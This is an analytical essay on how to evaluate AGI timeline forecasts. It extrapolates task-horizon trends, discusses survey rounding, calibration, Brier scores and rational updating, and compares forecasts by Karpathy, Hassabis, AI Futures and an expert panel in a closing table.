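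Revenue is easy to measure, but it's hard to say how much revenue would show that programmers had become unnecessary. Extrapolating revenue growth can also quickly produce absurd results. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in 2028 if it kept growing at the same rate. AI Futures expects revenue growth to slow, and uses a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year instead of the tenfold growth of recent years.

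All three proxies gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. He says he chose the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. But he judged the inputs for all three calculations, and all three use the same underlying model. The update also concedes that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The agreement shows that his beliefs about task length, uplift and revenue are consistent with one another, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

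The forecasters also adjust the model's results. With Halstead's inputs, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is too confident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moves his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. All their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments impose. Someone who expects strict regulation could accept every number in the model and still give a later date.

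### What a ten-year forecast has to reject

If the task horizon doubles every four months, it will double thirty times in ten years and grow about a billionfold. Starting from 16 hours, it would reach tasks that take one person more than eight million working years. Even if each doubling takes 196 days, it would reach about 3,200 working years. AGI, as people usually define it, doesn't require a horizon nearly this long. So a forecaster with a ten-year median must either expect the trend not to continue or believe that task horizons don't measure the abilities AI still needs.

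One way to justify a ten-year forecast is to argue that the trend in task length will slow. If a horizon of one working year is enough for AGI, seven doublings have to last ten years, an average of 17 months each. If the first takes four months, each later doubling would have to take nearly 50% longer than the one before. That would be a dramatic slowdown, but a plausible one, because training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate for ten years without becoming extraordinarily expensive.

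Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, prices fall as Cotra assumed, and training runs don't get any longer. Ten more years of 3.6-fold annual growth would multiply the computing used in the largest run by about 370,000. Computing would be 16 times cheaper, so the run would cost about $23 trillion, which isn't far below the annual output of the United States. With Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP, spending would have to stop growing this fast in about six years. Algorithms could still improve after that, though the pace might slow if researchers need more and more computing for their experiments.

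Cotra's 2022 forecast fits this argument. Her probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. She explained that the spending boom can't last if it doesn't lead to transformative AI, and that each year is less likely to bring success once the boom ends. But she put the slowdown around the 2040s, and it would have to come much earlier to explain a ten-year median.

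The other possibility is that a long task horizon isn't enough. Part of the gap is reliability, since METR's figure is the length of task at which a model fails half the time. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, the tasks it completes 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Requiring 99% reliability over a working year adds about six doublings to the original seven. At four months per doubling, these assumptions give a total wait of about four and a half years, which is considerably longer than without the reliability requirement but still less than a decade.

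A bigger gap may be between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and scorable results, while much real work involves vague goals, other people and changing information. Wiblin regards this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. He describes attempts to measure it, including a simulated vending-machine business and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. These experiments are small and rather odd, but they test how AI handles messy work, which a longer coding task may not.

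Models could close the gap between METR's tasks and messy work in much less than ten years. If their time horizons on messy work are a hundred times shorter but double just as quickly, the delay is 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. A forecaster who expects a long delay has to think that ability at messy work grows much more slowly, or that it depends on something more training won't supply, such as continual learning. Either would be a real reason for a later date, but the forecaster would then need a way other than METR's trend to estimate how long the missing ability will take.

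Either way, a forecaster can learn something well before the decade is over. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Two working weeks is 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach an 80-hour horizon around the end of 2026, although METR would need longer tasks to confirm it. If horizons were still well below 80 hours around the end of 2028, the case that the trend had broken would be much stronger.

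### Finding the wrong input

The main advantage of a stated mechanism is that people can use new evidence to recalculate the date. Crox, for example, could put Epoch AI's measurements of algorithmic progress into Davidson's model and get a new date. By contrast, nobody could calculate how Karpathy's ten-year estimate should change when his view of coding agents did. With a stated mechanism, a forecaster who changes the date also has to say which input changed.

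It also makes it easier to see when the date depends more on the chosen values than on the mechanism. Kokotajlo has recalled replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, a sceptic can suspect that people choose values until the date looks reasonable. Alexander's review gives some reason to doubt this in Cotra's case. Cotra found only two studies that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, so she had little other evidence to choose from. But she had considerable freedom in adjusting the studies' results and weighting the anchors.

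Sarma and colleagues want people independent of the forecasters to test influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. Crox's assessment is a good example of such a test, but it came five years after Cotra's report. By then Cotra had already changed her median, mostly for other reasons.

A calculated date is not necessarily more accurate than an intuitive one. In an earlier version of the AI Futures model, Lifland's inputs gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. He distrusted the result and gave 2030 instead, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Someone who guessed in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2035 may turn out to be closer than Cotra. But if they gave no reasons, nobody could have found the mistake in their guess or calculated a corrected date.

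## How to tell an estimate from a round number

Most people who give a date for AGI don't publish the calculations behind it, so a listener has to judge the number from whatever the speaker says about it. Ten years is a suspiciously round number, but people give round numbers whether or not they have thought about the question.

### What rounding shows

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) examines how people in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, answered questions about the percentage chance of future events. It found strong evidence of rounding, and some people rounded more coarsely than others. It proposes using all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely they round, then reading each answer as a range. If someone only answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. If they also use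 40 and 60, it probably means 45% to 55%.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people's rounding patterns stayed quite stable between 2002 and 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, so a person who carefully distinguishes 2% from 5% may still give 50% as a rough answer.

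People also round dates that are decades away. *A long life in good health* reports a survey in which 1,064 people estimated the age at which they would die, on average 38 years away. Multiples of ten made up 41% of the answers and multiples of five made up 71%. Without rounding, those shares would be about 10% and 20%.

Readers can treat an AGI date as a range in the same way. Suppose a forecaster only uses 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, and picks whichever is proportionally closest to their real median. "Ten years" then means a median of about 7 to 14 years. The forecaster's own uncertainty is much larger than this rounding error. With a constant hazard rate and a ten-year median, there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 1.5 and 33 years from now, so changing "ten" to "eleven and a half" would add very little information.

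A round date is only weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careless forecasters always give a multiple of five and careful ones do so 70% of the time. If a listener initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careless or careful, hearing "ten years" should raise their probability of carelessness from 50% to just 59% (1 / (1 + 0.7)). An unrounded date isn't a sign of care either, since any spreadsheet can produce a year and a month.

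Rounding does more damage to probabilities, at least when skilled people forecast near-term events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied 888,328 forecasts from a world politics tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

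They then divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and scored it again. Scores across all forecasters worsened by about 2% on average. The superforecasters' scores worsened by 40% on average and by 10% on the median question. With only two ranges, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", scores across all forecasters worsened by 31%. Small differences between the best forecasters' probabilities evidently contained real information, even though 49% of all the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of ten percentage points.

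Friedman and colleagues note that people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't show what happens over several years. But they suggest taking more care with the odds than with the date. The lowest of the seven ranges runs from 0 to 14%, and a government would probably prepare differently for a 1% chance of AGI within five years than for a 14% chance.

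### What a ten-year date can do for the speaker

A speaker may also choose a number for its effect. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, reviews sociological research on how predictions about new technologies work in practice. Predictions attract money and recruits, and they help people who have never met work towards the same thing, so a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Van Lente has described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once funders and competitors take a promise seriously, the researchers who made it have to deliver, and other companies start similar projects because they fear being left behind.

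Ten years works well for raising funds because it is close enough for investors to hope for a return and far enough away to allow for some failures. It can also calm people who fear for their jobs by suggesting they have time to prepare. And it protects the speaker's reputation, because most listeners will have forgotten the date before anyone can show it was wrong. Forecasters have less reason to be accurate when they expect no one to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found no sign that the people who ran and funded even the best-known long-range forecasting studies ever went back to check the results.

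Someone raising money benefits from an earlier date, while someone calming the public benefits from a later one, so knowing only that a speaker has a motive isn't enough to tell which way to correct the number.

According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to prompt action, but that acknowledgment doesn't cover his date. His motive also proves little about his forecast, since someone who sincerely believed AGI was two years away would want governments to pay attention too.

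A company head who would predict AGI within three years regardless of the evidence may still be right. Readers should look for other evidence rather than conclude that the forecast is wrong, just as a homeowner should check for a wet ceiling when a roofer who profits from repairs would say that any roof leaks.

Listeners can rarely find out what a speaker's motives are, but they can check several things about the forecast itself.

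### A defined event

A forecast needs an event that people could later agree had or hadn't happened. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its assessment of a prediction by looking for a claim that could turn out to be false. One author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study that author's paper closely to find out what would count as one.

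Open Philanthropy collected old forecasts that show the difference. A 1972 forecast predicted that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, so we can say the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high. In 1964 somebody predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody can score that forecast without first deciding whether a chess computer counts, or a program that does well only on IQ tests.

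The events that are easiest to define precisely are often not the ones people care about. A forecaster could define AGI as an exact score on a particular test, and a system could then reach that score without being able to do most jobs. A precise definition lets people check whether a forecast date was right, but it gives them no reason to believe the date.

### A range with odds

Vague words can hide a large disagreement about the odds. According to Friedman and colleagues, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Hassabis's "very good chance" of AGI within five years could be misunderstood in the same way.

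Stated odds also let readers judge a forecaster's record. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the odds were accurate if each prediction was given a 50% chance, but far too high if each was given 90%.

A forecaster can pass this test by giving a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. "Between 2027 and 2100, with 80% confidence" is properly stated but almost useless to a planner. A forecaster can also easily give a range narrower than they believe, as Hassabis probably did with "plus or minus a year". Finding out which mistake a forecaster has made takes a set of forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI will provide only one outcome.

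### Inputs that would move the date

If no finding would change a forecaster's date, the date doesn't depend on evidence. So a listener can ask what the forecaster would have to learn to say five years instead of ten, or twenty. The answer also shows where people really disagree. Armstrong and colleagues note that experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other, and that stating the hidden assumptions can narrow the dispute to a question that someone might be able to settle.

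One way to find hidden assumptions in a forecast that extends a trend is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and consider whether the trend would still have held. A model of Hanson's, for example, treats the arrival of hunting, farming and industry as a series that can be used to predict the next revolution. The Industrial Revolution could plausibly have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, so the regularity in the series may be partly an accident. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, holds up better, because it is hard to think of a small change to history that would have broken it.

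The same exercise is useful for the trend in METR's task horizons. Suppose researchers had learned how to train language models to reason step by step several years later than they did. If the trend comes mainly from spending on computing, horizons might have grown at much the same rate anyway. If it comes from a few particular ideas, the doubling time would have been longer, and the actual doubling time could lengthen when such ideas run out. A forecaster who extends the trend for years is making an assumption about what drives it, knowingly or not.

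But an input can change the date in a model without having anything to do with AGI. Armstrong and colleagues warn that varying a model's inputs tests its robustness more than its accuracy.

### The same answer to a reworded question

The AI Impacts survey put the two forms of the HLMI question to different people, so no respondent had to notice the 17-year gap between the results. A single forecaster can answer both forms and try to reconcile the answers.

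One way to check a forecaster's answers is to compare the chances given for different periods. With a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in twenty-five. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters' answers about nuclear weapons and national borders with those a constant rate implies. For 10 and 25 years, the two differed by eight percentage points on average. Most forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised it less for the longer periods than a constant rate implies, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number.

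A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten is implying that its chance of arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, averages about 2% for the first five years and 11% for the next five. These forecasts are consistent, but the forecaster should be able to explain the fivefold increase. For instance, they might expect a particular discovery to take about five years and rapid progress to follow.

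Consistent answers can still be wrong, and a person can learn to answer consistently without knowing any more about AI. In the study of nuclear weapons, the specialists forecast more accurately and their answers fitted a constant rate better, but the difference in consistency was small enough to be due to chance.

### Something to check within two years

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast for ten years, so it is much more useful if it implies something about the next two. The RAND review gives examples of events that should make people reconsider a long timeline. Sarma and colleagues say the assumptions behind one would need revision if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research.

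People with early and late dates have to disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose that someone who expects AGI in three years gives an 80% chance that AI will automate half of AI research by late 2028, while someone who expects it in ten gives 20%. A listener who found the two equally credible should become 80% confident in the first forecaster if it happens and 20% confident if it doesn't. If the two had instead given 95% and 90% chances of a record score on some benchmark next year, a record would raise the listener's confidence in the first forecaster only from 50% to 51%.

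This may be why predictions about 2025 didn't distinguish people in AI Digest's survey who expected HLMI early from those who expected it late. Most forecasters haven't said which near-term events would count against their forecasts. If they choose the events afterwards, they can easily find some that fit.

A forecaster can also be right about the next two years for the wrong reasons. Someone who expects AI to stall in 2030 and someone who expects AGI in 2031 might agree about everything that happens before 2030.

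### Revision with the evidence

A forecaster can keep putting AGI ten years away without making a mistake, so it is easier to judge how they revise the chance of AGI by a fixed year. At a constant hazard rate of 6.7% a year, someone who in 2025 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 should give it 29% in 2030 if it still hasn't arrived, because only five years remain. If they still say 50% in 2030, something else must have raised their estimate, and they should be able to say what.

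*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a more general way to examine changes of mind, using two measurements. If a person gives an event probability *p*, their uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero when they are certain either way. Their movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

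It follows from the principle that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a forecaster moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The average value of *q* has to be *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

A person about to see two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement (the sum of squared changes) is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

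Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, then 20%, then 60%, then 50% again. The changes are −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1, so the movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.26. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the question is settled. This person has already moved slightly more than that, but their uncertainty is still 0.25, the same as at the start.

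That suggests they are irrational but doesn't prove it. The result is about averages, and an unlucky forecaster can receive striking evidence in one direction and then equally striking evidence in the other. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be too much for luck to explain well. For a single forecaster starting at 50%, their simplest proof gives a threshold of 5, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about 1.31. Our forecaster would have to go through the whole cycle six times to pass even the lower threshold.

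The comparison is much more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to several thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 political events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Since ordinary forecasters overreact, somebody who changes their AGI forecast after every new model is probably overreacting too.

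The method doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of changes in an expected value could be rational if we don't know how uncertain the person was. Hassabis shortened his forecast from 5–10 years to 2–3 years, but to test whether he moved too much, we would need his probability of AGI by the same fixed year each time.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

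These tests would be pointless if nobody could forecast ten years ahead, and surprisingly little evidence shows whether anyone can. When Open Philanthropy's researcher looked for old forecasts of ten years or more to score, most of them were too vague, gave no probabilities, or had nothing to compare them with. A comparison matters because a forecaster can have an excellent record by predicting only easy things, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

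The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids many of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

People who had studied nuclear weapons professionally were better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would acquire them, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a benchmark that used the actual frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

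Specialists had no advantage on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for everybody else. In both subjects, forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, but the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders.

The study therefore shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but not that anyone can do so for AGI. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and none of the questions was about when a new technology would be invented. Forecasters could also see which countries already had weapons programmes in 1988. Forecasting AGI may be a little like that if AGI depends mainly on computing power that companies are already buying, but forecasters have nothing comparable to look at if it depends on an idea that nobody has had.

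The researchers also describe a problem with judging people by their record in quiet times. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Similarly, someone who says every year that AGI won't arrive in the next twelve months will be right every year until it does.

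### Whether asking for reasons favours bad models

One could object that these tests favour elaborate models over good judgement. A forecaster with an elaborate model can list its inputs and probabilities, while someone with excellent judgement may only be able to say "about ten years". Cotra's model would have passed nearly every test in 2020, even though its estimate of algorithmic progress was badly wrong.

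Some evidence supports the objection. Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists forecast about one country per minute and gave no reasons, yet they still showed skill. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped to make significant advances towards AI in a single summer, with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. They concluded that the proposal should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard of the time, but that Dreyfus's criticisms turned out to be more reliable. People working on AI may also have good reasons for their forecasts that they want to keep secret from competitors.

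But most of the tests don't require a model. Someone with only a hunch can still say what they mean by AGI, give odds for several years, check that the odds fit together, and name something they would be surprised to see by 2028. They don't have to explain how they reached the number or reveal any secrets.

A forecast given without reasons can also earn trust if the forecaster has a good record. The organisers of the forecasting tournament chose superforecasters by their scores, whatever their methods, and most of them went on forecasting well in later years. If someone had correctly dated several inventions as difficult as AGI, it would be sensible to listen to them even if they couldn't explain how they did it. Nobody has such a record. When a forecaster offers neither a record nor reasons, a listener can't tell excellent judgement from a guess.

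The objection does show that failing a test isn't evidence that a date is wrong. It also gives a good reason not to trust a model more just because it is longer. A model with forty inputs deserves more trust than one with four only if people have measured the other thirty-six, or at least have good reasons for the values they chose.

### Four forecasts compared

The table applies the tests to four of the forecasts described in earlier sections.

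| Test | Karpathy, October 2025 | Hassabis, October 2026 | AI Futures, August 2026 | Expert panel median, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Partly: an agent one would hire, and later AGI | Partly: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Mostly: a company would sooner lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding | Yes: most of the panel agrees that a closely specified system exists |
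| Range with odds | No | Two to three years, without odds | Yes | Yes: 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Inputs that would move the date | Names defects, but not how much each matters | Names missing abilities, but not how much each matters | Yes | Not for the median, though panellists can give reasons |
| Same answer when reworded | Unknown; he gave a decade for two different events | Doubtful: in January he gave both five to ten years and roughly even odds by 2030 | Three methods agree, but the same person chose the inputs | Unknown; wording moved AI Impacts' date by 17 years |
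| Checkable within two years | Very little | Nearly: the date itself falls in 2028 or 2029 | Yes: Kokotajlo's inputs point to an automated coder in spring 2028 | Not the date itself |
| Revision with evidence | No new date since his view of coding agents changed | Progress on agents explains part of the change | Yes: the group says which inputs it changed | Possible to follow, because the institute surveys the same panel repeatedly |

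AI Futures does best, though its date isn't necessarily the most likely to be right. Its advantage is that people should be able to tell by 2028 if its guesses about how much AI already helps programmers are badly wrong.

The panel does well on the definition and the odds, but much less well on the inputs. If its median moved from 2050 to 2045, a reader couldn't tell from the median whether the panellists had seen better AI systems, changed their minds about regulation, or followed other people's forecasts. The institute would have to get that information from the reasons individual panellists give.

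Karpathy does worst, which is a little unfair because he was answering questions in a long conversation and never presented the decade as the result of a study. Karpathy's column might have been considerably better if Patel had asked him what chance he gave AGI by 2030, whether he would give the same date for an intern and for a machine that can do any job, and what an agent would have to do by 2027 to make him say five years instead of ten.
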